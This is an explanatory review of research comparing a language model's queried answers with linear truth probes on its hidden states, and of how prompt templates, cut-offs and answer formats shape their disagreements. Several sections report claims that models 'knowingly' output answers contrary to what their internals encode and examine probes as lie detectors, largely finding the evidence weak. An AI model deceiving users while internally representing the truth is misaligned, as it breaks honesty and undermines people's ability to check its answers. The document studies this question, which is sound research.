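# How prompt format changes a language model's answers and their disagreement with truth probes

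## Asking a model and reading its hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Researchers can use such a model to judge whether a statement is true in two ways. The first is to query the model, which means asking it and taking the answer from its output. The second is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to sort true statements from false ones using the numbers the model computes internally while it processes the question. The two results often disagree. Changing the layout or wording of the prompt, the text given to the model, can also change either result, even when the question's meaning stays the same.

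*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the disagreement with the question "Is Sting a police officer?" Sting is a musician best known from the band The Police, so the right answer is no. In the example, the model gives *yes* a high probability, while a probe on its hidden states rates *no* as more likely.

### From text to next-token probabilities

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The Sting question is about six tokens long. The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The small model described in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and uses about 768 numbers for each token it processes.

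These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step (the "MLP") transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, write this as

*u* = *h*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + Attn(*h*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and then *h*⁽ˡ⁾ = *u* + MLP(*u*),

where *h*⁽ˡ⁾ is the token's hidden state at layer *l*. It is a running sum of everything that the layers have contributed so far. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, the size studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), six tokens produce nearly 800,000 such numbers.

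The last token's position matters most because its hidden state is the only one that can depend on the whole prompt, and the model uses that state to predict the next token. Attention runs only backwards, so the hidden state of "Sting" cannot depend on "police", which comes later. To make the prediction, the model multiplies the last token's final hidden state by a matrix (the "unembedding") that has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities: token *i* gets e^*zᵢ* divided by the sum of e^*zⱼ* over the whole vocabulary.

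### Querying

Liu and colleagues define querying a model as ranking the candidate answers *a* by *p*(*a* | *q*), the probability of each answer given the question. Suppose that after the Sting question the model gives *yes* a probability of 0.22 and *no* 0.03. The query then favours *yes*, even though the remaining 0.75 goes to tokens such as "He" or "The", which could begin many different sentences.

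Since the leftover probability gives little information about Sting, researchers often compare only the probabilities of the two answer words: 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.03) = 0.88. Liu and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of *true* and *false* this way on two of their three datasets. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses the same fraction for the letters A ("correct") and B ("incorrect"), with six worked examples in the prompt.

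This two-word probability depends only on the margin, the logit of one answer word minus the logit of the other. With *m* = *z*(yes) − *z*(no), the probability of *yes* is σ(*m*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*m*), where σ is the sigmoid function. In the example, *m* is about 2, so the probability of *yes* is about 0.88. The two words tie when *m* is zero, and the answer becomes *no* when *m* is negative.

A researcher can also force the model to choose between the two answers. Some commercial interfaces accept a "logit bias", a number that the software adds to the logit of a chosen token. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) adds 50 to both answer tokens, which in practice rules out all other tokens without changing the margin between the two. A further bias on one of them changes the probability at which the answer switches. For instance, if 2.2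 is subtracted from the logit of *yes*, the model outputs *yes* only if its two-word probability was at least 0.9, so the Sting answer would change to *no*. With enough such questions, a researcher can estimate a probability that the interface never displays.

The third variant, which is closest to ordinary use, is to let the model write freely and then look for an answer in the text. Unlike the other variants, this can fail because the text may not contain a recognizable answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 8 billion parameters to judge 1,200 logical conclusions by answering YES or NO. In 113 cases the response contained neither word. Accuracy was 84.8% for free text and 94.3% when they restricted the same model to the two answer tokens. A figure for a model's answers therefore means little unless the reader knows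 which variant produced it.

### Training a probe

Training a probe requires labelled examples. In a typical procedure, *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, runs both texts through the model, and saves the last token's hidden state at every layer. For example, "Is Sting a police officer? No" is labelled 1 and "Is Sting a police officer? Yes" is labelled 0. *LUMOS* then trains a separate classifier for each layer to predict the label, and keeps the layer whose classifier does best on a set of development questions.

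The classifier is usually logistic regression, which computes

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*).

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the examples labelled 1 get a high *p* and those labelled 0 get a low one, usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model does not change. In a toy example, the hidden state for the text with the answer "Yes" is (0.2, −1.1, 0.7), the weights are (1, 2, −0.5), and *b* is 0.3. The weighted sum is −2.35, and adding *b* gives −2.05. The sigmoid of that is 0.11, so the probe's estimate of the chance that "Yes" is correct is 11%. To get a distribution over answers, Liu and colleagues computed this probability for each candidate and rescaled the results to sum to one.

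Villuri and colleagues point out that the margin in a two-word query is a weighted sum, *u*·*h*, where *h* is the final hidden state and *u* is the unembedding row for one answer word minus the row for the other. The query thus computes σ(*u*·*h*), which is similar in form to a probe's σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). But the model's original training set *u* for predicting text in general, and the query has no adjustable *b*. Researchers fit the probe's weights to labelled examples of the exact task and can choose which layer to read, so the probe should have an advantage.

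### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

Three measures recur in this literature, and they can diverge on the same data. The margins below are invented.

| Question | Right answer | Margin (yes minus no) | Query's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Sting a musician? | yes | 3.0 | yes | 0.95 |
| Is Sting a police officer? | no | 2.0 | yes | 0.88 |
| Is Sting English? | yes | 1.0 | yes | 0.73 |
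| Is Sting a chess grandmaster? | no | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 |

Accuracy is the share of right answers. All four margins are positive, so the answer is always *yes*, and accuracy is 50%.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores, not on the tipping point. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. In the table, the true item scores higher in three of the four possible pairs. The musician question outscores both false items, and the question about being English outscores the grandmaster question but not the police officer one. The AUC is therefore 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Subtracting 0.8 from every margin flips the grandmaster answer to *no* and raises accuracy to 75%, but it doesn't change the order or the AUC.

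Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call predictions calibrated if the probability assigned to outcomes matches how often they occur. Of a hundred answers given at 70% confidence, about seventy should be right. In the table, the average confidence is 80% but half the answers are wrong, so the query is overconfident. To measure calibration error, Kadavath and colleagues sort predictions by confidence into ten groups of equal size and average the gap between confidence and accuracy. With two groups, one at 70% confidence and 60% accuracy and the other at 90% and 70%, the gaps are 10 and 20 points, so the error is 15 points. AUC does not measure calibration. Halving every margin in the table would move the confidences towards 50% without changing the AUC or the accuracy.

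AUC also shows where in a model a probe works. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, Villuri and colleagues found probe AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.60 up to layer 4, rising to about 0.95 by layer 16. They chose the layer using training data alone, because picking the best of many layers on the test questions would inflate the probe's AUC. They also tested each probe on a logical structure left out of its training, repeating this for each of thirty structures.

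### What a successful probe does not show

A probe that separates true statements from false ones shows that the hidden states contain something that correlates with truth, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that this limitation arises because the probe is trained separately from the model, without taking the model's predictions into account. The hidden states can therefore contain information that does not affect any answer.

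In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small models, with only two layers, to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could recover the nesting depth from the hidden states, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Yet deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy on those versions at all. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, on a scale from 0 to 1. A further test suggested that attention does use the depth signal to select the matching bracket, so calling the signal "unused" may be slightly too strong even here.

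A probe can also fail to recover information that a model uses, so its failure doesn't prove that the information is absent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, probes recovered little about the count from some hidden states, although swapping those states changed the model's prediction.

Evidence is mixed on whether models use the directions found by probes for yes-or-no answers. Ding and Zhang asked models about cause and effect in stories that contradict common sense. In one model, removing an answer-related direction from the hidden states eliminated 96% of the difference between the output distributions for a question and the same question with cause and effect swapped. But pushing the hidden state along that direction barely affected the yes-or-no answers. Copying in the entire hidden state from a matching commonsense question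 corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. The model evidently uses something in that state, but shifting it along this one direction is not enough to control the answer.

A probe may also score well for reasons other than detecting truth. It may memorise its training examples. The usual check, which Belinkov describes, is to train a second probe on random labels and see how far the real one beats it. The wording of the statements may also reveal the label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on only the letter and word sequences in a well-known collection of true and false statements. They were near chance on most of its datasets but scored 0.97 to 0.99 on two datasets of number comparisons, so an equally high probe score there is little evidence that the probe detects more than the wording. Transfer is a harder test. When Garg trained the text classifier on number comparisons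 and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, against 0.97 for the published probes. Those probes closed (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the text baseline and a perfect score, which is much better evidence that they pick up something about truth.

### One question in three templates

Both methods need each question to be put into a prompt template, a fixed wording and layout that stays the same across a dataset. Here is the Sting question in three templates, with slashes for line breaks.

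| | Prompt | Answer tokens | What differs from the first template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is Sting a police officer? / Answer: | yes, no | – |
| 2 | Is Sting a police officer? / Answer with exactly one word: YES or NO. | YES, NO | an instruction replaces the cue "Answer:"; capital letters; a full stop at the end |
| 3 | Question: Is Sting a police officer? / Choices: / (A) No / (B) Yes / Answer: | A, B | labelled fields; the options are visible, with "No" first; letters replace the answer words |

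The instruction in the second template comes from Villuri and colleagues, and the lettered layout of the third follows Kadavath and colleagues. A reader would see the same question in all three templates, but they give the model different inputs at every step described above. The last token is a colon in two of them and a full stop in the other, and different text comes before it, so the hidden state at that position differs. That alone can change the results of both the query and the probe. The query result can also change because "yes", "YES" and "B" are separate tokens with separate rows in the unembedding matrix, so the margin measures the hidden state along a different direction each time.

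When the probe is right and the query is wrong, the disagreement can be read as a sign that the model has the right answer and outputs another one. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that liken this to deception in humans, but they sort the disagreements into kinds, only one of which fits that description. Orgad, Toker and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, write more about hidden knowledge than about lying. They say a model may encode the correct answer and still consistently generate a wrong one. On either reading, a probe might work as a lie detector, and a wrong answer would be a reason to doubt the model's honesty as well as its competence. The case for both readings is much weaker if a new line break or a different pair of answer words can make the disagreement disappear.

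## How disagreements between queries and probes were first sorted

By 2023 several groups had found that probes were more accurate than queries, and some described the difference in terms of lying. Liu and colleagues tested that description by checking how confident the query and the probe were when they disagreed. Usually at least one had low confidence, which is not what we would expect if the model represented the right answer internally but output a different one. But each experiment used a single prompt template, so part of the pattern may come from the template's wording.

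### The case for lying

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a probe, trained without labels, for finding what models know, "distinct from what they say". The probe reads the hidden states for each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" attached and once with "No". It is trained to find a direction along which the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe's accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 62.8% for plain queries.

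About half of that gap had little to do with what the model knew. When Burns and colleagues adjusted each query's decision threshold so that the model gave both answers equally often, query accuracy rose to 67.2%. For GPT-J, which Liu and colleagues also studied, this correction raised accuracy from 53.2% to 56.0%, while the probe trained without labels reached 61.7%. An ordinary logistic regression trained with labels reached 78.1%.

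The same work also tests more directly whether a model's outputs can diverge from its hidden states. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, expecting models to imitate the errors. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's query accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is good evidence that a prompt can make a model's answers less accurate without making the probe less accurate, though this prompt was designed to produce wrong answers.

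Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made the stronger claim in their title, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a small neural network on the hidden states for five topics at a time, and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% on OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA2-7b, using the best layer of each. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, without worked examples, was never more than 52% accurate. The model tended to favour the token "true", so Azaria and Mitchell gave it a few worked examples and compared each answer with the average answer instead of with an even split. Accuracy rose to only about 54%, so for this model, favouring one word does not explain the low accuracy of direct queries.

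The body of the paper is milder than the title. Azaria and Mitchell list three reasons why a model may produce a false sentence, and none involves an intention to mislead:

- The model commits to one token at a time. After "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings are left.
- A fact can have many correct phrasings that share the probability among them, so that a single false phrasing comes out on top.
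- Software often picks the next token at random in proportion to its probability, and sometimes it picks a bad one.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) makes the strongest claim, attributing low scores on TruthfulQA largely to cases in which the model "knowingly provides answers that deviate from its internal concept of truthfulness". TruthfulQA is a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the usual test selects the answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability. A direction read from the hidden states identified the right answers much more often than this test did. The paper also offers evidence that the direction affects behaviour. Adding vectors derived from contrasting prompts to the hidden states raised a 13-billion-parameter chat model's score on the usual test from 35.9% to 54.0%.

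Yet the paper also describes a query in which the model rated how truthful an answer was on a scale of seven verbal expressions. This query did notably better than the usual test, particularly in larger models. Kadavath and colleagues, whom Liu and colleagues also cite for the deception reading, had seen something similar when their models could see the TruthfulQA options and answer with a letter. The larger models were well calibrated, and the tendency of bigger models to do worse on this dataset did not appear. If a new question format recovers some of the missing answers, at least that part of the shortfall is a poor reason to call a model dishonest.

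### Two models and three datasets

Liu and colleagues used GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. Both had been trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns such a model into a chat assistant. The results therefore cannot rule out that this later training could lead models to mislead users.

The questions came from three existing datasets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions that people typed into a search engine. SciQ contains science exam questions, each with a correct answer and several wrong ones. CREAK contains claims about well-known people, places and things that a reader can judge true or false with some knowledge and common sense.

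For each model and dataset, Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final layer's hidden states. The model's answers to queries also depend on this layer, but another layer may suit a probe better. In Azaria and Mitchell's experiments with OPT-6.7b, probe accuracy was 64% at the final layer and 71% at layer 20. With LLaMA2-7b, it was 71% at the final layer and 83% at layer 16. A probe on a better layer might have been confident in more of its correct answers, which would have raised the count of "deception".

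On CREAK, querying GPT-J gave the right answer 50.4% of the time, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. With two possible answers, 50.4% is about chance. A model that called every claim true would score about the same on an evenly split dataset, so accuracy alone can't show whether a model lacks the answers or has a bias towards one word (its threshold offset) that hides them.

The gap of 20.6 points is the share of questions on which only the probe was right minus the share on which only the query was right. The first share could be anywhere from 20.6%, if the query was never right when the probe was wrong, to 49.6%, if the probe was right on every question the query got wrong. If the two made their errors independently, only the probe would be right on about 35% of the questions, and only the query on about 15%. A query that amounts to guessing therefore produces many disagreements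 in both directions, even if the model conceals nothing.

### The nine cells

Liu and colleagues investigated such gaps by plotting each question as a point, with the query's probability for the right answer on one axis and the probe's on the other. They divided both axes at ⅓ and ⅔. A method is confidently wrong below ⅓, unsure between ⅓ and ⅔, and confidently right above ⅔.

| | Query confidently wrong | Query unsure | Query confidently right |
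|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confidently right** | "deception" | heterogeneity | agreement |
| **Probe unsure** | confabulation by the model | agreement | heterogeneity |
| **Probe confidently wrong** | agreement | confabulation by the probe | heterogeneity |

Confabulation here mainly means that the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe of its hidden states is inconclusive. In "deception", the probe clearly favors the right answer, but the model confidently gives the wrong one. Liu and colleagues keep "deception" in quotation marks because their grid does not measure intent.

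Heterogeneity, a looser category, means that queries do better on some questions and probes do better on others, so it can't be identified from a single question. The cells with that label become informative when a researcher counts the questions on each side of the diagonal.

In most of the combinations that Liu and colleagues tested, confabulation and heterogeneity accounted for many more of the disagreements than "deception" did. Deception would have accounted for a large part of them if models were hiding answers and probes were finding them. The plots also tended to look similar on both sides of the diagonal. Liu and colleagues concluded that queries and probes are different ways to get a prediction, each with its own errors.

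That symmetry can only be approximate when accuracy differs as much as it does on CREAK. The grid can also hide part of an accuracy gap. If the query gives the right answer a probability of 0.45 and the probe gives it 0.55, the query is wrong and the probe is right, so the claim adds to the probe's lead. But the grid counts the claim as agreement, in the central cell, because both are unsure. A probe could in principle gain its whole advantage from such claims.

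### What the cut-offs do to the counts

The number of "deceptive" answers depends on the choice of ⅓ and ⅔ as cutoffs. The next table applies three choices of cutoff to five invented questions. With a single cutoff at ½, neither the probe nor the query can be classed as unsure, so every question that the probe gets right and the query gets wrong counts as "deception".

| Query's probability for the right answer | Probe's probability for it | Cut at ½ | Cuts at ⅓ and ⅔ | Cuts at 0.2 and 0.8 |
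|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.89 | "deception" | "deception" | "deception" |
| 0.12 | 0.60 | "deception" | confabulation | confabulation |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | "deception" | "deception" | agreement (both unsure) |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | "deception" | heterogeneity | agreement (both unsure) |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | agreement (both wrong) | confabulation | confabulation |

Depending on the cut-off, the same five questions contain four, two or one cases of "deception". Liu and colleagues' cut-off of ⅔ is a low bar for confidence in everyday speech, which makes the small share of "deception" they found more persuasive. A cut-off of 0.8 or 0.9 could not have increased the number of cases. The effect on the share of disagreements that count as "deception" is harder to predict, because stricter cut-offs also move many other disagreements into the central cell.

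A two-word probability of ⅔ corresponds to a margin of ln 2, or about 0.69, so a query counts as unsure when its margin is between −0.69 and 0.69. A shift of 1.4 can move a question from confidently wrong to confidently right. In the invented example of the previous section, the margin for *yes* on "Is Sting a police officer?" was 2.0, which gave the right answer a probability of 0.12. If the probe gives *no* a probability of 0.89, the question counts as "deception". Suppose a different template lowers the margin by 1.5, to 0.5. The probability of the right answer rises to 0.38, the query becomes unsure, and the question moves to a heterogeneity cell, although the answer is still *yes*. Dividing all the margins in the dataset by four would also lower this one to 0.5, without changing any answers.

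The cut-offs also assume that a number means the same thing on both axes. This assumption was a problem when Azaria and Mitchell tested their probes on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. With the threshold at 0.5, the final-layer probe was right 62% of the time. They then used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, about 0.87, and accuracy on the rest was 71%. For that probe and those sentences, a reading of 0.8 was better treated as false, but a grid with a cut-off at ⅔ would have counted it as a confident "true".

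### Calibration, ensembles and fine-tuning

The grid suggests that probes do better mainly on questions where neither method has strong grounds for an answer. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers, not to a larger share of confident, correct answers. The queries' stated confidence predicted their accuracy less reliably than the probes' confidence did.

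Turning all confidences down towards 50% would leave every answer the same, but a probe can also change some answers, which is how calibration could improve accuracy. Suppose the query is confidently wrong on a hundred questions, and the probe's readings for the right answers are spread between 0.4 and 0.6. If half of those readings are above 0.5, the probe gets fifty of the questions right without being confident about any of them. An accuracy table would show a large advantage for the probe, while all hundred questions would count as confabulation in the grid.

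An earlier thesis, Liu's *Truthfulness in Large Language Models* (2023), also suggests this. Liu found that a linear probe on the last layer improved accuracy by reducing confidence in incorrect answers, but was less effective at pushing the model towards correct ones. If the hidden states had already contained the right answers in usable form, we might have expected the probe to be better at pushing the model towards them.

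Heterogeneity leads to a prediction of its own. If queries and probes are good at different questions, a mixture of the two should beat both. Liu and colleagues combined them as a weighted average,

*p*(*a* | *q*) = λ · *p*_query(*a* | *q*) + (1 − λ) · *p*_probe(*a* | *q*),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the query counts. Take λ = 0.4 and two questions. On one, the query gives the right answer 0.12 and the probe gives it 0.80, so the mixture gives 0.53. On the other, the query gives the right answer 0.90 and the probe 0.30, and the mixture gives 0.54. Each method alone gets one question right, and the mixture gets both.

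In some cases the mixture was more accurate than either the probe or the query alone. This is evidence against the idea that the probe simply reads off what the model conceals, because the query would then add nothing and the best λ would be zero. The gain is weaker evidence about why the probe and the query differ, since averaging two noisy predictors often improves accuracy, whatever the source of their errors.

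The comparison is also uneven because only the probe has been trained on the task. To correct for this, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model, continuing its training on examples from the dataset, and then queried it. The fine-tuned model beat the probe. They got a similar result in an experiment outside the paper, in which they replaced the labels with a consistency objective like the one Burns and colleagues used.

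So the probe's lead over an untrained query is weak evidence that probing gives special access to the truth. The experiment can't rule out that fine-tuning works so well because the model already contained the answers. But fine-tuning can adjust billions of weights, while a linear probe on GPT-J has 4,096 and one constant, so the trained query had more room to learn the task from scratch. The result does show that the probe's higher accuracy isn't enough to conclude that the model contains knowledge its answers leave out.

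### Two remarks on format

Liu and colleagues report in a footnote that other query formats made no striking difference. But in the limitations section they note that each experiment used one template, and they expect that better prompts would probably change the distribution of disagreements substantially, especially on CREAK.

The two remarks are compatible if the footnote concerns the few formats tested and the limitation concerns the many that were not. They may also concern different quantities. A format can leave accuracy almost unchanged and still move many questions across the lines at ⅓ and ⅔, as the example with the divided margins shows. A change is most to be expected on CREAK, where GPT-J's query answers were close to guessing. A prompt that raised their accuracy to 65% would have to correct the answers to at least 14.6% of all claims, and each of those claims would move to a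 new cell in the grid or at least to a new position within its cell.

Format also varied between the datasets. For BoolQ and CREAK, Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities of "true" and "false". For SciQ, they scored the dataset's own answer strings, such as the name of a gas or an organ. A difference in results between SciQ and the other two datasets therefore partly reflects how the model was queried, and no experiment in the paper separates this effect from that of the dataset itself.

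Scoring strings makes the result depend on their wording and length, a problem that a choice between two fixed words avoids. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are both right but split the probability if the model is not shown the options. Longer strings also tend to get lower probabilities, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b gave the false sentence "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". SciQ's answers are much shorter than these sentences, so length should have a smaller effect there, but it could still make a query look confidently wrong for reasons unrelated to science.

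Fixed answer words have a weakness too, because a model may favour one of them whatever the question. It can then answer many claims confidently but wrongly with that word. These errors count as "deception" if the probe happens to be confident about the claims, and as confabulation if it isn't.

Burns and colleagues used about nine prompts per dataset, and their results give a rough idea of how much a single template could mislead. For GPT-J, their probe was on average 5.7 points more accurate than the corrected query. Across prompts, the standard deviation of accuracy was 5.2 points for the query and 2.5 for the probe. If the probe stayed at its average accuracy, a prompt that raised the query's accuracy by one standard deviation would have nearly closed the gap, and one that lowered it by the same amount would have almost doubled it.

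## How much answers change with the format of the prompt

Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment, so their results cannot show how much a model's answers depend on the template. Other researchers have put the same questions into dozens or thousands of templates and compared the answers. In open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, removing a colon or moving an instruction can change accuracy by tens of percentage points. Large reasoning models from 2025 are far more stable on the few tests that include them. Researchers disagree about how much of the change comes from the models and how much from the rules for scoring their output.

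### Ways to measure sensitivity

The simplest measure is spread, the accuracy under the best template minus the accuracy under the worst. The standard deviation takes every template into account and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Spread | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
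| Model A | 82% | 80% | 78% | 80% | 4 | 1.4 |
| Model B | 75% | 55% | 85% | 65% | 30 | 11.2 |
| Model C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% | 30 | 13.0 |

Model B's mean is 70%, so its distances from the mean are 5, −15, 15 and −5. Their squares average 125, which gives a standard deviation of 11.2 points. Models B and C have the same spread, but B's accuracy varies across all four templates, while C does badly under only one. If C also scored 70% under eleven more templates, its spread would still be 30 points, but its standard deviation would fall to 7.5. Adding templates can never reduce the spread, so comparing spreads is risky when studies used very different numbers of templates.

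A rank correlation measures whether two templates put the models in the same order. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*K*(*K*² − 1)),

where *K* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks under the two templates. Template 1 ranks the models A, B, C, and template 3 ranks them B, A, C. Two models move by one place, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The average over all six pairs of templates is 0.42. A value of 1 means the same order every time, and −1 means the reverse order.

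These measures all use average accuracy, which can stay constant while individual answers change. Suppose a model gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong under one template, and the reverse under another. Its accuracy is 50% both times, so the spread is zero. PromptSensiScore, which Zhuo and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares templates question by question. For each question, it averages the difference in score over all pairs of templates, then averages the results over all questions. In this example, PromptSensiScore is 1, the highest possible value.

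POSIX, an index that Chatterjee and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses probabilities instead of scores. With *N* templates, let *xᵢ* be the question in template *i*, *yⱼ* the model's response under template *j*, and *Lⱼ* the length of that response in tokens. Then

POSIX = 1/(*N*(*N* − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*Lⱼ*) · |log *p*(*yⱼ* | *xᵢ*) − log *p*(*yⱼ* | *xⱼ*)|.

If a model answers *yes* with probability 0.88 under one template and 0.62 under another, the index is |ln 0.62 − ln 0.88| = 0.35, even though the answer is the same. Such changes in confidence matter for the comparison with probes because Liu and colleagues sorted disagreements by confidence as well as by answer.

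*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) also examines prompts individually. It generates variations of 11,469 prompts and tests whether one can predict which wordings a model will answer correctly.

### Changing only the layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied formatting changes that few readers would think alter a prompt's meaning. They wrote a grammar that builds prompt formats from interchangeable parts. A field consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A format joins several fields with a spacer, such as a line break or two vertical bars. For lists, such as answer options, the grammar also sets the label type (letters, numbers or Roman numerals) and its wrapper, as in "(A)" or "[A]".

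Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors. "Question: Is Sting a police officer? / Answer:" is equivalent to "QUESTION - Is Sting a police officer? / ANSWER -", but not to a version that uses "Query" instead of "Question". Further rules exclude odd layouts, such as one with a line break after each descriptor but none between the fields.

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 model calls. FormatSpread, the search procedure that Sclar and colleagues built, estimates the best and worst accuracy with far fewer:

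1. It gives every format a probability distribution over its possible accuracy, centred on the accuracy of the task's original format. If that accuracy is 60%, the distribution is Beta(7.5, 5).
2. It draws one random value from each distribution and picks the format with the highest draw.
3. It tests that format on a small batch of new questions and updates the distribution. If the model gets 16 out of 20 right, Beta(7.5, 5) becomes Beta(23.5, 9), with a mean of 72%.
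4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used half the budget. Promising formats get most of the tests, but a format with few tests so far has a wide distribution and still gets an occasional turn.
5. It uses the other half to search for the worst format in the same way, keeping all the counts from the first half.

With 51,200 calls, about a sixth of the full number, the estimate was within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the same number of calls equally among the formats gave an estimate within 4 points.

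Sclar and colleagues applied this to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in each prompt. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. A search over 320 formats found a median spread of 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, and the largest spreads were 88 and 56 points. The effect remained with bigger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions.

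Some of the largest differences in accuracy came from a single formatting change. LLaMA-2-7B sorted short passages into four types of stereotype with 4.3% accuracy when colons followed the words "passage" and "answer", and with 82.6% accuracy when spaces replaced the colons. Most single changes had smaller effects. When Sclar and colleagues ranked the valid answers by probability, 11% of single changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more.

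No format was good for every model. If one format beat another with LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so with LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For other pairs of models, the figure was between 56% and 61%. The choice of format can therefore decide which model looks better. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, switching to another format reversed the order by at least 2 points about 14% of the time.

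Accuracy doesn't change smoothly from one format to the next, either. When Sclar and colleagues made two single changes to a format in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what a random order would produce. A researcher therefore can't find the best template by improving a mediocre one step by step, and can't assume that similar templates will give similar accuracy.

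### Changing the wording

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions instead. GPT-3.5 generated about 5,000 paraphrases for 25 tasks, and an annotator removed the 10 to 16% that were faulty. The researchers then ran up to 16 open models, with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, on 100 questions per paraphrase.

Changing one word could help one model and hurt another. In prompts that asked for a word that "excludes" a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. The individual accuracies that Mizrahi and colleagues list for this task are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests one test item per letter of the alphabet. If so, accuracies of 19% and 81% correspond to 5 and 21 right answers, a difference too large to be chance. The smaller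 differences in the list are less certain.

To compare the rankings of models across all paraphrases at once, they used Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every template ranks the models identically and near 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. *W* was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on fifteen harder ones. In 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates produced rankings that mostly contradicted each other. The values of *W* are better evidence than this last result, because 200 templates form almost 20,000 pairs, and some of those would disagree by chance if the models were close in accuracy.

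Mizrahi and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit the purpose. A developer who can pick the template cares about the best accuracy, while one whose users write their own prompts cares more about the average across templates. The two can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best template and 17% on average.

Scores from a benchmark's own template may also overstate how well models perform. In a smaller test of four older OpenAI models, the original instructions gave higher scores than the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases.

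### Option order and answer labels

Multiple-choice questions also require choosing how to order and label the options. Sclar and colleagues found that the type of label had a clear effect on accuracy in 45% of tasks, while the brackets around it had no clear effect on their own. Alkaeed describes an experiment by Guan and colleagues in which reordering the options lowered GPT-4's score by about 2 to 3 points.

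Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) varied option order and labels together with other features of the prompt to build *DOVE*, a public collection of more than 250 million model outputs. They took 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and made 6,552 versions of each question, using every combination of six types of label, seven separators between options, six option orders, thirteen phrasings, and prompts with or without worked examples. The main study covers five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

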